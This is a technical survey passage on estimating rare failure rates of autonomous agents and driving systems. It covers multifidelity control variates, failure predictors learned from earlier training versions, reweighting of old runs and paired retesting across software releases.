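A tester can also combine the two methods by drawing both the pairs and the extra cheap runs from a proposal q and weighting every verdict. Kang shows that the usual formulas for dividing the budget still hold, except that ρ becomes the correlation between w(x)·C and w(x)·G over draws from q. The break-even table also applies to this correlation.

The correlation under q can be quite different from the nominal one. Under nominal conditions, almost every scenario passes in both simulators, and the correlation depends on the few where at least one fails. Under q, failures are common. If q draws only from the cheap simulator's failures, in proportion to their nominal probabilities, its verdict is always 1 and the weight is always p_L. The weighted verdict is then a constant, which can't correlate with anything, so the control variate contributes nothing.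 Chakroborty and colleagues likewise note that the covariance between the weighted verdicts shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches the cheap simulator's failure set.

The control variate can reduce variance more when the proposal q is looser. Suppose that half the draws from q are failures in the cheap simulator and the other half are scenarios that are safe in both simulators. Suppose also that recall is 1 and the tester already knows p_L accurately. The table gives the number of runs of the expensive simulator needed for a 10% error at two levels of precision.

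| Precision | Correlation, nominal draws | Correlation under q | Runs with importance sampling alone | Runs with a control variate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 900 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 122 | 22 |

The control variate corrects for chance variation in how many draws fail in the cheap simulator. When precision is 0.9, nearly all of those failures are real, so this variation accounts for most of the error. When precision is 0.2, most of the error comes from not knowing which of those failures are real, which the correction can't reduce. The correction can also cancel variation in the weights, because both verdicts in a pair carry the same weight.

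*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a theoretical case where such a correction matters more as failures become rarer. In place of a fast simulator, it uses a quadratic approximation to the boundary of the failure region. The failure probability under this approximation has an exact formula. The relative error of the original importance sampler grows as the event becomes rarer, but adding the approximation as a control variate keeps the error bounded. The proof covers a slightly truncated version of the estimator, which gives the same result as the full version with high probability. An agent's failure boundary may be too irregular for a quadratic approximation, particularly if the agent fails in several unrelated ways.

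The tester has to choose the coefficient β, which normally requires estimating the covariance between the weighted results. Pham and Gorodetsky, in *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators*, extend multifidelity importance sampling with control variates and account for the uncertainty in the coefficients. They also derive how many samples are enough to guarantee a lower variance. Chakroborty and colleagues object that this approach requires repeating each estimate, either with many more runs or by splitting the available runs into small batches.

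Their own method avoids estimating the covariance. It sets β to the ratio of the weighted expensive failures to the weighted cheap failures. The correction formula then reduces to

estimate of p = p_L × [Σ w(xᵢ)Cᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)Gᵢ].

The tester first estimates p_L with a method such as subset simulation in the cheap simulator, then makes the paired runs. Suppose 800 equally weighted draws produce 400 failures in the cheap simulator and 80 in the expensive one. If p_L = 0.00005, the estimate of p is 0.00005 × 80/400 = 0.00001. Any percentage error in p_L causes the same percentage error in the estimate of p.

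The proposal multiplies the nominal density by 1/(1 + exp(b·h(x))), where h(x) is the cheap simulator's safety margin. At b = 0 this factor is one half everywhere, so the proposal equals the nominal distribution. As b grows, the proposal concentrates on inputs where the cheap simulator fails. The tester does not need to know the normalizing constant, because it appears in both sums and cancels. The method requires the cheap simulator to fail, or come close to failing, wherever the expensive one fails.

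Chakroborty and colleagues also provide a diagnostic that needs no further runs. They estimate κ = p_both/p, which is the recall, and look for a value of at least one half. The reason is easiest to see for nominal draws. With β = p/p_L and rare failures, the variance of C − βG is approximately

p + (p/p_L)(p − 2p_both).

Plain Monte Carlo has a variance of about p per run. The control variate reduces this only if p_both is more than half of p, which makes the second term negative. If precision and recall are both 0.75, this choice of β cuts the variance by 50%, compared with 56% for the best possible β. If both are 0.4, it raises the variance by 20%. Chakroborty and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, adding their proposal cannot increase the variance for any fixed β. Passing the test therefore implies an improvement over plain Monte Carlo, but the control variate may not improve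 on importance sampling alone.

They recommend relying mainly on importance sampling and using the control variate to correct for an imperfect proposal. They describe their method as about as efficient as other combined methods, so its main advantage is that it is easier to use. The driving simulators in Sorokin and colleagues' experiments fall well short of the diagnostic's threshold, with recall of 11% for one system and 25% for the other. If the paper's text is right about the direction of the disagreements, recall is even lower, at 6.5% and 9.3%.

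## Learning from weaker versions where a new version will fail

A tester without a good coarse simulator can use earlier versions of the agent, whose runs may already have been recorded during training. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this method in 2018 and called it a continuation approach. A reliable agent fails too rarely for the tester to learn directly where it fails, so the tester learns where less reliable earlier versions failed and uses that to predict where the finished agent will fail.

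Each record contains a scenario x, the version v of the agent that faced it, and whether the run failed. Here v is the stage of training, plus the amount of random noise in the agent's actions if the training software added noise to make it explore. A neural network fitted to the records gives f(x, v), the estimated chance that version v fails in scenario x. The tester leaves out the earliest records, from a time when the agent failed almost everywhere, and sets v to the finished agent. To estimate p, the tester then

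1. draws a scenario from the nominal distribution and calculates f;
2. accepts the scenario with probability √f, and otherwise draws another;
3. runs the agent once on each accepted scenario and records C/√f;
4. averages the recorded values and multiplies by K, the average of √f over a much larger batch of nominal scenarios.

Steps 1 and 2 produce draws from the proposal q(x) = π(x)√f(x)/K, so K/√f is the usual importance weight. Errors in f cause no bias if f is above zero wherever the agent can fail. Scoring a scenario takes only a pass through a small network, so the tester can reject thousands of scenarios for each one that the agent runs.

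### Why the square root is the best choice

The ideal proposal described earlier, the nominal distribution restricted to failing scenarios, assumes that the scenario alone decides the outcome. The agents in the 2018 study can fail in one run of a scenario and pass in the next, and this changes the ideal. As before, let c̄(x) be the true chance of failure in scenario x. The only part of the variance that depends on q is

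∫ c̄(x) π(x)²/q(x) dx.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a lower limit on this integral:

(∫ π√c̄ dx)² ≤ ∫ c̄π²/q dx × ∫ q dx.

The last factor equals 1 because q is a probability density. The two sides are equal only if q is proportional to π√c̄, which is therefore the best proposal. If c̄ is always 0 or 1, then √c̄ = c̄, so the earlier ideal still holds.

It might seem more natural to sample scenarios in proportion to c̄ itself. But if q is proportional to π·c̄^α, the integral becomes

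∫ π·c̄^α dx × ∫ π·c̄^(1−α) dx,

which is the same for α and 1 − α. If every scenario has some chance of failure, sampling in proportion to that chance (α = 1) has exactly the same variance as plain Monte Carlo (α = 0). The minimum lies halfway between them.

Suppose hard scenarios make up 0.01% of the nominal distribution and the agent fails in 9% of them. Moderate scenarios make up 1%, and the agent fails in 0.01% of those. It never fails in any other scenario, so its failure probability is p = 0.000009 + 0.000001 = 0.00001.

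| Sampling rule | Share of runs on hard scenarios | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, leaving out the safe scenarios | 1% | 101,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of the chance of failure | 23% | 17,000 |
| In proportion to the chance of failure | 90% | 101,000 |

Under the last rule, only a tenth of the runs use moderate scenarios, and each failure in those runs has a weight of 0.1. The square-root rule reduces that weight to 0.013. Drawing 17,000 scenarios this way requires scoring about 130 million, which is feasible for a small network.

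Reliability engineers have the same problem when their simulators have random outputs. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) also looks for the sampling density that gives the estimate the lowest variance, and *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) allows several runs of each sampled input. The true chance of failure is unknown in both cases, as it is here, so Uesato and colleagues let the tester adjust the exponent. They suggest that a value above one half may work better if f is too high, and a value below one half if f is too low.

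### Only the shape of the predictor matters

To explain why weak versions can be informative about a strong one, Uesato and colleagues consider a predictor that splits into two factors:

f(x, v) = g(x) · h(v).

g describes how difficult a scenario is for any version, and h describes how prone a version is to failing. Suppose an earlier version fails once in 100 runs and the finished one once in 100,000. Collecting 1,000 failures takes 100,000 runs of the earlier version but 100 million of the finished one. Because g is the same for both versions, the tester can learn it from the earlier one with a thousandth as many runs.

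The finished agent's h remains almost unknown, because that agent has hardly ever failed, but it cancels out of the proposal:

q = π√(g·h) / ∫ π√(g·h) dx = π√g / ∫ π√g dx.

A predictor that overestimates every failure probability by a factor of 100 gives the same proposal and weights as an accurate one. It also ranks scenarios in the same order, and a search for failures needs only that ranking.

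Real agents improve unevenly, so g changes between versions. Suppose there are two kinds of hard scenario, each making up 0.1% of the nominal distribution. Earlier versions failed nine times as often in the first kind as in the second, but further training reversed this, so the finished agent fails in 0.1% of the first kind and 0.9% of the second. Estimating its failure rate with a 10% error would take about 16,000 runs with correct predictions and about 37,000 with the outdated ones, still far below the 10 million that plain Monte Carlo needs. Sampling in proportion to the outdated f would take 91,000 runs, so taking the square root also limits the damage from a wrong predictor. A kind of failure that earlier versions never showed is a greater danger, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient in that case.

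### The driving and humanoid experiments

The study tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drives a car around a randomly generated track, described by 12 numbers, and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, a humanoid robot starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. Each agent trained for roughly 270,000 episodes. The predictors learned from the last 150,000 of these for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

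In the search experiments, the predictor scored 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, and the researchers ran the agent only on the highest-scoring one. They repeated this with new scenarios until the agent failed. In the estimation experiments, they counted how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true p with 95% probability.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
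| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Typical gain in search | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate p, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate p, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Gain in estimation | about 15 times | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents. Fitting the network takes about 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including this time, the search for a failure was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

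The gains are much smaller for estimation, which has to cover every kind of failure. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three is also a loose target. A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes will fall only four or five times on average in 510,000, and reducing the error to 10% would take about 11 million episodes of plain Monte Carlo.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their results show good coverage, because a badly undersampled kind of failure would make the estimates vary wildly. They could check their estimates against values of p measured with 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. However, an estimator that missed half of p would still be within a factor of three of the true value. The predictor also did better than plain Monte Carlo at other tolerances, which makes such a large omission less likely. As a further safeguard, the humanoid's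 predictor compared each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the training records and gave a higher chance of failure when none was very similar.

The researchers also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid checkpoints, spaced evenly through training after the early period of frequent falls. Plain testing used 500,000 episodes, more than training did, but found no failure in 36 of the checkpoints, so a developer would have had to choose among those at random. Using the predictor's estimates, the researchers quickly eliminated the weak versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice. To check these results, the researchers measured the reliability of all 50 by plain Monte Carlo, which took 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time.

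### Why replaying old failures can find nothing

A developer could skip the predictor and rerun the scenarios in which earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues also tested this, starting with the most recent failures and the least noisy versions. For the humanoid, rerunning past failures found a new one after a median of 10,000 episodes, 11 times faster than random testing but about 300 times slower than the predictor.

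For one of the five humanoid agents, replay found no failures because the agent had learned to handle every starting pose from which it had fallen during training. It still fell from other poses, but the search had to use random testing instead and needed about 220,000 episodes. Training corrects the same failures that are recorded for replay, so those scenarios can become the safest ones to test while similar ones remain dangerous.

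Replay also found no failures in the driving task, for a different reason. The agents had trained on sharper turns than the nominal distribution contains, which cut their failure rate roughly twentyfold. Fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur under nominal conditions, and none of those produced a failure. The predictor still worked because it had learned how a track's shape affects the chance of a crash and could apply this to gentler tracks.

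In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly training records go out of date by rerunning thousands of recorded scenarios with the final agent in three tasks: parking a car among other vehicles, keeping a humanoid upright, and driving on a winding road. Their counts imply these approximate figures for the records as a low-compute source.

| Task | Precision: recorded failures that failed again | Recall: the final agent's failures that the records already showed |
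|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 70% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 43% |
| Road driving | 62% | 56% |

Replaying only the recorded failures would therefore have missed between 30% and 57% of the scenarios in which the final agent failed. Learning is probably not the only reason that different scenarios failed. In the humanoid task, 845 verdicts changed, but the overall failure rate only fell from 7.0% to 6.6%. Many of these scenarios may have a moderate chance of failure, so the verdict of a single run depends on luck. Unlike a list of old failures, a predictor can average over that luck by combining similar scenarios.

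### How well the predictors have held up

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, independently tested the search method on three similar tasks, fitting their own predictors to the training records. The table gives the average number of failures each search method found with 100 scenarios. Their own method, Indago, changes old failures step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. The version in the table uses a genetic algorithm, which also combines scenarios.

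| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Road driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest score among random scenarios (the 2018 method) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Replay of training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| Indago | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The 2018 method did no better than random testing on the humanoid, and replay beat it on parking and road driving. Its predictors were weak on records held back from training. The parking predictor had 24% precision and 17% recall, and the road-driving predictor did about as badly. The humanoid predictor had 62% precision and 48% recall, so predicting recorded outcomes well did not guarantee a good search.

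In another experiment, Biagiola and Tonella made the training scenarios easier, which left only 17 usable training failures for parking and 13 for road driving. Replay now found one or two failures in each task and was indistinguishable from random testing in parking and humanoid control. Indago's search, starting from random scenarios and guided by a predictor of pass or fail, found about three in every task. When the predictor learned instead from a graded score, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road, Indago found 12 failures for the humanoid and 10 for road driving, but only 3 for parking, where the score was just the length of the episode. Near misses can therefore replace scarce failures as training data, if the score measures closeness to failure.

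The predictor in *DreamTest* uses more of the training record. It learns a world model from every recorded step, including how the agent tends to act, instead of mapping a scenario directly to a chance of failure. For a new scenario, it simulates several possible runs inside that model and averages the predicted outcomes. With ten models and 50 test runs, Xu and colleagues found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in road driving. With the best competing predictors, they found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance.

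Xu and colleagues counted a failure as new only if its scenario did not match a recorded failure. This mattered in road driving, where one search based on their predictor produced an average of 36.8 failures, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the training records. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses the related problem of searches that keep finding similar failures by extending Indago with a second objective that rewards variety among the scenarios.

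None of these speedups comes close to the 3,100 times in the original study, and most couldn't have, because the agents failed too often. Even a perfect search, which would find a failure on every run, is only 1/p times as fast as random testing, where p is the agent's failure rate. The humanoid in *DreamTest* failed in 6.6% of scenarios, so the largest possible speedup was about 15 times. The later studies therefore provide little evidence about agents that fail once in 100,000 runs.

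They also measure search rather than estimation. Xu and colleagues warn that their scores may not be accurate probabilities, because they gave the model extra examples of failures during training. They use only the order of the scores. Estimation by importance sampling would also need the ratios between scores to be roughly right. If one scenario is a hundred times as likely to fail as another, its score should be roughly a hundred times as high, or the weights will vary too much.

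### Passing a search policy from one version to the next

The predictors above use only the start of a run. In many tests, the danger comes from later events, such as a pedestrian stopping halfway across the road. A tester can then train an adversary that chooses a disturbance at each step, but usually has to start from scratch whenever the agent changes. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) instead reuses what earlier adversaries learned.

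Their adversary learns a function Q(s), which gives a value for each possible disturbance in situation s. The value is high if the disturbance is likely to lead to a failure without being too improbable. For a new version of the agent, they combine the functions from k earlier versions with one learned from scratch:

Q(s) = w₀(s)·Q_new(s) + w₁(s)·Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s)·Q_k(s).

A small network sets the weights, which add up to 1 and depend on the situation. The adversary can therefore rely on an old solution where it still works and on the new one elsewhere. If no old solution is useful, the network can put all the weight on Q_new.

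Corso and Kochenderfer tested this in two simple simulations. In the first, the adversary chases an agent around a grid. In the second, it controls a pedestrian crossing in front of a car with a blind spot. Each simulation had one series of gradually improving agents and another of about equally competent agents that behaved differently. In the improving series of cars, the blind spot narrowed from 30° to 6° over ten versions.

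For the improving agents in the grid, reuse made it possible to match an adversary trained from scratch with up to 50% less training. In some of the driving tests, it took less than a tenth of the training. The adversary's head start shrank in later versions, probably because fewer of the old failures remained.

Old solutions were harder to use directly when the agents behaved differently. If one car has a blind spot on the left and the next has one on the right, a strategy that worked on the first may have to be mirrored to work on the second. In the grid, the basic method needed more training in such cases than starting from scratch. Adding a learned transformation before and after each old solution fixed this and cut training by up to half.

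Retraining only the last layer of the previous network, a simpler form of reuse, also gave a good head start. But in three of the four series, the resulting adversary ended up performing worse than one trained from scratch. A team that reuses its old adversary this way could find fewer failures because the search is weaker, and wrongly conclude that the agent is safer.

These savings leave out the training of the earlier adversaries, which is reasonable if the developer had to test the earlier agent versions anyway. Like the adversaries in multi-fidelity reinforcement learning, these adversaries find failures but do not estimate p.

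### Reuse across releases of a driving system

A company that regularly updates its driving software faces this problem with every release, but the review *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) found little systematic research on it. Retraining a driving policy can change its behaviour anywhere, so testers can't skip scenarios that seem unrelated to the update. Ordinary software testing, by contrast, assumes that a change affects only nearby parts of a program.

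One response is to test variations of each old failure instead of replaying it exactly. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) identifies the cause of a known failure and generates a family of scenarios that share it. After an update, engineers rerun the whole family to see whether the problem persists, has weakened or is gone. This guards against a fix that works only for the recorded case. However, the share of the family that still fails doesn't estimate p, because the scenarios are variations on one failure rather than draws from the nominal distribution.

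Another approach combines data from several earlier versions. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a network on simulated runs from several development versions of the company's planner, the software that decides how the car moves. Of these runs, 5,600 had collisions or near misses and 80,000 did not. Using several versions made the network more likely to learn which situations are difficult in general, and Waymo applied it to a substantially different planner. The data came from normal development work, so they required no extra runs. But Waymo used the predictions to choose training scenarios, which doesn't show how well they would estimate a failure rate.

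*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) makes a more specific assumption to choose a small set of tests. It treats the new vehicle's chance of an accident in each scenario as a weighted average of the chances for several known driving models, from cautious to aggressive. An average can't be lower than its smallest component, so a vehicle that is safer than all the models would not fit. The factorised predictor from 2018 allows for that case because h can be as small as needed. Neither assumption allows for a new vehicle that fails where all the earlier ones were safe.

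Such failures are a concern because updates can introduce new problems. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, also at Waymo, warn that importance sampling based heavily on known failures is poor at finding new ones. Their method fits a Gaussian process to a few dozen simulations of the current planner, then chooses further simulations where the outcome is uncertain and similar situations are common in the driving logs. In tests on real driving data, it found ten times as many problems as plain Monte Carlo or ordinary importance sampling. Its estimate of the failure rate had one-fifteenth the variance of plain Monte Carlo's and one-sixth that of importance sampling's.

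A predictor trained on earlier releases could supply such a model's initial estimates, which the new simulations would then correct. Sinha and colleagues also suggest using a distilled planner, a smaller network trained to imitate the full one, as a source that takes less compute to run. Because it imitates the current planner, it could reproduce new faults that an old release lacks.

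## Reusing the recorded runs of earlier versions

A failure predictor trained on old logs helps a tester choose scenarios, but every verdict in the estimate still comes from a new run. Sometimes the estimate can include the old verdicts too. If both versions choose their actions at random with known probabilities, the tester can use the old version as the proposal distribution and correct for the change in behaviour with importance weights. If the probabilities are unknown, the tester can run both versions on the same scenarios and estimate how much the failure rate has changed.

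### The weight of an old run

Let s_t be everything the agent sees or remembers at step t, and a_t the action it takes. The probability of a complete run is

P(run) = start(s₁) × Π [agent(a_t | s_t) × env(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)],

where start is the nominal distribution of scenarios, env is the environment's response, and the product runs over all T steps. Both versions face the same scenarios and the same environment, so these terms cancel when the tester divides the new version's probability by the old one's. What remains is

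w = Π new(a_t | s_t) / old(a_t | s_t).

In *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) use this weight to train a policy repeatedly on one batch of runs. A tester can estimate the new version's failure probability by averaging w·C over the old runs. The tester doesn't need to know how likely a pedestrian is to step out, only how likely each version is to react in a given way. Suppose the old car ignores a pedestrian with probability 0.2 at each step and the new one with probability 0.1. A run in which the old car ignores the pedestrian three times and hits her gets a weight of (0.1/0.2)³ = 0.125.

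The log must contain the agent's inputs and actions at every step, along with the old version's action probabilities or a saved copy of that version that can recompute them. Both versions also have to choose their actions at random. A language model that samples its text does this for every token, but many robot controllers are deterministic. If the new version always picks one exact steering angle, the old version will almost never have picked the same one, and every weight is zero. If the old version was deterministic, it never tried other actions, so reweighting its runs can't account for the failures those actions would have caused. Developers often add noise during training and switch it off afterwards, which rules out reweighting even when the logs are complete.

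### How the weights degenerate with length

Suppose both versions draw each action from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the new version's mean is d standard deviations from the old one's. If an old action lies z standard deviations from the old mean, in the direction of the new one, the ratio of its probability density under the new version to that under the old is exp(dz − d²/2). Under the old version, z is a standard normal variable, so exp(2dz) averages exp(2d²), and the squared ratio averages exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²). The squared weight of a whole run of T actions therefore averages exp(T·d²).

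Metelli and colleagues measure how many new runs the old ones are worth with the effective sample size, which is the number of old runs divided by this average. The table gives this size for 10,000 old runs of 100 steps each.

| Shift in the mean action, in standard deviations | Average squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

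With a shift of 0.3, half of the new agent's runs would have a weight above 90, but the old agent produces such a run only about once in 740 runs. Most old runs have a weight near 0.01, so the estimate from a single test will usually be too low.

Shifts in several joints add up in the exponent. For a robot with 20 joints, each shifted by only 0.1, the average squared weight over 100 steps is exp(20), or nearly 500 million. Changing the amount of noise is just as damaging. If the new version has half the old standard deviation and the same mean, the squared ratio averages 1.5 per step and about 10¹⁸ over 100 steps. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) likewise warns that the variance easily grows exponentially with the length of a run. The problem is smaller for early failures, because actions after the failure don't matter. With a shift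 of 0.3, the average squared weight after 20 steps is only 6.

The effective sample size covers all runs, most of which are passes, so a tester interested in failures should also look at the weights of the failing runs. If a run's weight is unrelated to whether it fails, estimating p = 0.00001 with a 10% error takes 27 million old runs at a shift of 0.1, compared with 10 million new ones. Reweighting helps more if the old version failed more often than the new one. If the old version failed once in 1,000 runs, its failures have an average weight of 0.01. If those weights were all equal, 100,000 old runs would be enough for the same error, and a developer may well have that many on record.

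### Pooling runs from several versions

A log from training usually contains many versions, and weighting each run only against the version that produced it can go badly wrong. Suppose version A records a failure that the new agent is 500 times as likely to produce, which gives it a weight of 500. If version B was twice as likely as the new agent to produce the same run, that weight is needlessly large. Multiple importance sampling treats the whole log as draws from a mixture of the versions:

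estimate of p = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ · L_new(i) / [α₁L₁(i) + α₂L₂(i) + … ].

Here L_k(i) is the product of the probabilities that version k gives to the actions in run i, and α_k is the share of the N runs that came from version k. This choice of weights is called the balance heuristic. When A and B contribute equal shares, it reduces the weight of 500 to about 1. If a tenth of the pooled runs come from the new version, no weight can exceed 10.

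*Green Simulation* (Feng and Staum, 2017) studies this estimator for simulations that a company repeats with updated inputs. Its first example prices a bond that loses half its value if hurricane damage exceeds a limit. The forecast changes every six months, and each update gets 100 new runs. After 100 updates, pooling all 10,000 runs gave a variance 61 times lower than using the latest 100 alone, so the pooled estimate was about as precise as one from 6,100 new runs.

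The second example estimates the probability of large losses on two loans, with 1,000 new runs each week. After 52 weeks, pooling had cut the variance by a factor of 17. Weighting each run only against its own week worked at first, but the variance began to rise after about 20 weeks and eventually exceeded that of the new runs alone. Giving less weight to weeks with a higher estimated variance didn't solve the problem, because some of the estimates were too low.

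Old runs stay relevant in the hurricane example because the forecasts keep returning to similar values. An agent in training is more like the loan example, where the borrowers' finances drift away from where they started. Neither example involves a long product of ratios, because each run is reduced to one total loss or two company values. Feng and Staum caution that their method can work poorly when a change affects many independent random terms, as happens when the change is to an agent that acts a hundred times per run.

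Pooling requires evaluating every version on every run, but this usually takes much less computation than simulating the runs again. Storing the mixture probabilities keeps the work for each update proportional to the number of versions rather than to its square.

### When the new version trained on the same runs

All these weights assume that the old runs had no influence on the new version, which is not true of training logs. Eckman and Feng (2018), in *Green Simulation Optimization Using Likelihood Ratio Estimators*, demonstrate the resulting bias with two coin flips. The first coin is fair, and its result affects whether the second coin has a one-third or two-thirds chance of heads. Heads on the first flip makes the two-thirds chance more likely. Estimating the second coin's chance of heads from both flips, with the first weighted by the correct likelihood ratio, gives an average of 0.25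 for the one-third coin and 0.86 for the two-thirds coin.

If an agent learns to avoid its recorded failures, the estimate is likely to be biased downward. Suppose the agent can fail in 1,000 equally likely ways, and the log contains ten of them. If training eliminates only those ten, their weights and the estimate fall to zero, but the new version still fails 99% as often as before. Similarly, one of Uesato and colleagues' humanoids learned to avoid all its recorded falls but not other falls. A tester can avoid this bias by setting aside runs for the estimate and not using them to train the agent or choose between versions.

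### Adding a predictor to the weights

Doubly robust estimation combines reweighting with a model of how likely the agent is to fail. Let Q(s, a) be the predicted chance that the new version will eventually fail after taking action a in situation s, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the new version's possible actions. Written out step by step, Jiang and Li's estimator gives each old run the value

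V(s₁) + Σ w_t [c_t + V(s_(t+1)) − Q(s_t, a_t)],

where w_t is the product of the ratios up to step t, and c_t is 1 if the agent fails at that step and 0 otherwise. After a failure or the end of the run, V is zero. The first term is the model's prediction, and the sum corrects it with the weighted surprises along the way. If Q is always zero, only the weighted failures remain. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives the estimator as a control variate, with the model's predictions cancelling part of the random error.

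If the action probabilities are known and the model is fitted on separate data, errors in the model do not bias the doubly robust estimate. The name refers to the case where the tester must also estimate the probabilities. With enough data, the estimate is then still correct if either the probabilities or the model is right.

Jiang and Li found the method much more accurate than importance sampling on several benchmark problems. However, even a perfect model removes only the variance due to the agent's choice of actions, so the method helps little when failures depend mostly on chance events in the environment. Suppose the old car brakes late in 10% of runs and the new one in 1%, and only late braking can cause a collision. If late braking always causes one, a perfect model makes the estimate exact. If it causes one half the time, the variance falls by 47%, and if it causes one 1% of the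 time, the variance falls by only about 1%.

For tasks with no fixed end, *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) replaces the long product with an estimated ratio of how often the two versions encounter each situation. This usually gives much lower variance than weighting whole runs. Adding the model reduces the bias from errors in that ratio, but may not reduce the variance further.

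### Retesting both versions on the same scenarios

Paired retesting needs no action probabilities. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same scenarios with the same random seeds. Let a be the probability that only the old version fails (a fix), and b the probability that only the new version fails (a regression). Then

p_new = p_old + b − a.

With m pairs, the tester adds the observed difference to an earlier estimate of p_old. Each pair contributes −1 for a fix, +1 for a regression and 0 if the verdicts agree, so the estimate's variance is

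Var(estimate of p_old) + [a + b − (b − a)²]/m.

For rare failures, the last term is close to (a + b)/m. Shared failures add nothing to it. But the estimate for the earlier version must come from many more runs than the m pairs. If it comes from the same m old runs, the old failures cancel and the result is the new version's failure count.

Testing the new version alone has a variance of about p_new/m. If p_old is accurately known and the old verdicts are on record, pairing has a lower variance when a + b < p_new, where a is the rate of fixed failures and b is the rate of regressions. Since p_new = p_old + b − a, this condition simplifies to a < p_old/2. Pairing is therefore better when the update fixes fewer than half of the old failures, regardless of how many regressions it causes. If the tester has to rerun the old version too, each pair takes two runs and the condition tightens to 3a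 + b < p_old.

Suppose the old version fails with probability p_old = 0.00001, and the tester has recorded 1,000 of its failures. The update fixes 40% of them but adds 2 new failures per million runs, so the new version's failure probability, p_new, is 0.000008. The table does not include the small error in p_old.

| Test | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| New version alone, on nominal scenarios | 12.5 million |
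| Random pairs, with old verdicts on record | 9.4 million |
| Random pairs, with both versions rerun | 19 million |
| New version on all 1,000 old failures and a random sample of old passes | 3.2 million |

The last method is the best because measuring the fixes takes little compute. A thousand reruns show that 60% of the old failures remain, and the other runs are needed only to measure the regressions. But if the developer used those recorded failures for training, the reruns will overstate how many failures of that kind the update has fixed.

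An updated agent may not share enough failures with the earlier version. In Xu and colleagues' parking and humanoid tasks, about 60% of the recorded failures disappeared when the final agent faced the same scenarios, so adding the difference would have been worse than testing the final agent alone. Only the road-driving agent, for which 38% disappeared, met the condition. If the two versions run with different random seeds, chance adds to the disagreements between their results. Even with identical seeds, the versions can receive different random numbers for the same event once they act differently, unless the simulator ties each number to a particular time and event.

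A tester can limit the damage by multiplying the old results by a coefficient β below 1, as with any control variate. *Sim2Val* proposes using logs of an earlier policy in this way and treats the agent as a black box, but its experiments don't measure how much pairing two versions saves.

### How errors build up over many releases

A company could estimate each release's failure rate from the previous release's, but each estimated difference between releases adds its own error. Suppose the first estimate, p = 0.00001, comes from 10 million runs, and each later release gets 2 million new pairs of runs. The failure rate stays the same and 90% of each version's failures recur in the next, so each release has one fix and one regression per million runs.

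The relative error is 10% at first, 14% after one release, 17% after two and 30% after eight. If the failure rate had halved by the eighth release, the same absolute error would be 60% of the true value. Each pair takes two runs, so the company could instead run each new release 4 million times on its own, and the error would be 16% at the original failure rate.

A coefficient below 1 stops the build-up:

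new estimate = new rate in the pairs + β × (previous estimate − old rate in the pairs).

Only a fraction β of the previous error then carries over to each release. With β = 0.6, the relative error in this example settles at about 15%, barely better than testing each release separately. If 99% of failures recurred, a β of 0.87 would reduce it to about 8%. Chaining is therefore most useful for small updates.

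Testing every release on one fixed set of scenarios would also stop the errors from adding up, because the intermediate verdicts cancel out. But developers who see the results may fix those particular scenarios and leave similar ones dangerous. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that reusing test feedback requires either fresh evidence or a statistical correction. They also point out that a risk limit for one round is not guaranteed to hold over a robot's lifetime. If each of ten rounds has at most a 1% chance of a safety violation, the chance of at least one violation can be as high as 10%.

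### Changes that make old runs unusable

Reweighting works only if the update changes nothing except the probabilities of the agent's actions. Feng and Staum make the equivalent assumption that new inputs affect the random draws but not the logic of the simulation. Many ordinary updates to an agent violate this assumption.

| What changed | Reweighting old runs | Paired retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights only | Works if actions are random and the weights don't vary too much | Works if enough failures recur |
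| Sensors or image processing | Impossible unless the tester can recreate the new inputs | Still possible |
| Action interface | Usually impossible | Still possible |
| Scaffold, the software that gives a language model its prompts, tools and memory | Usually impossible | Still possible |
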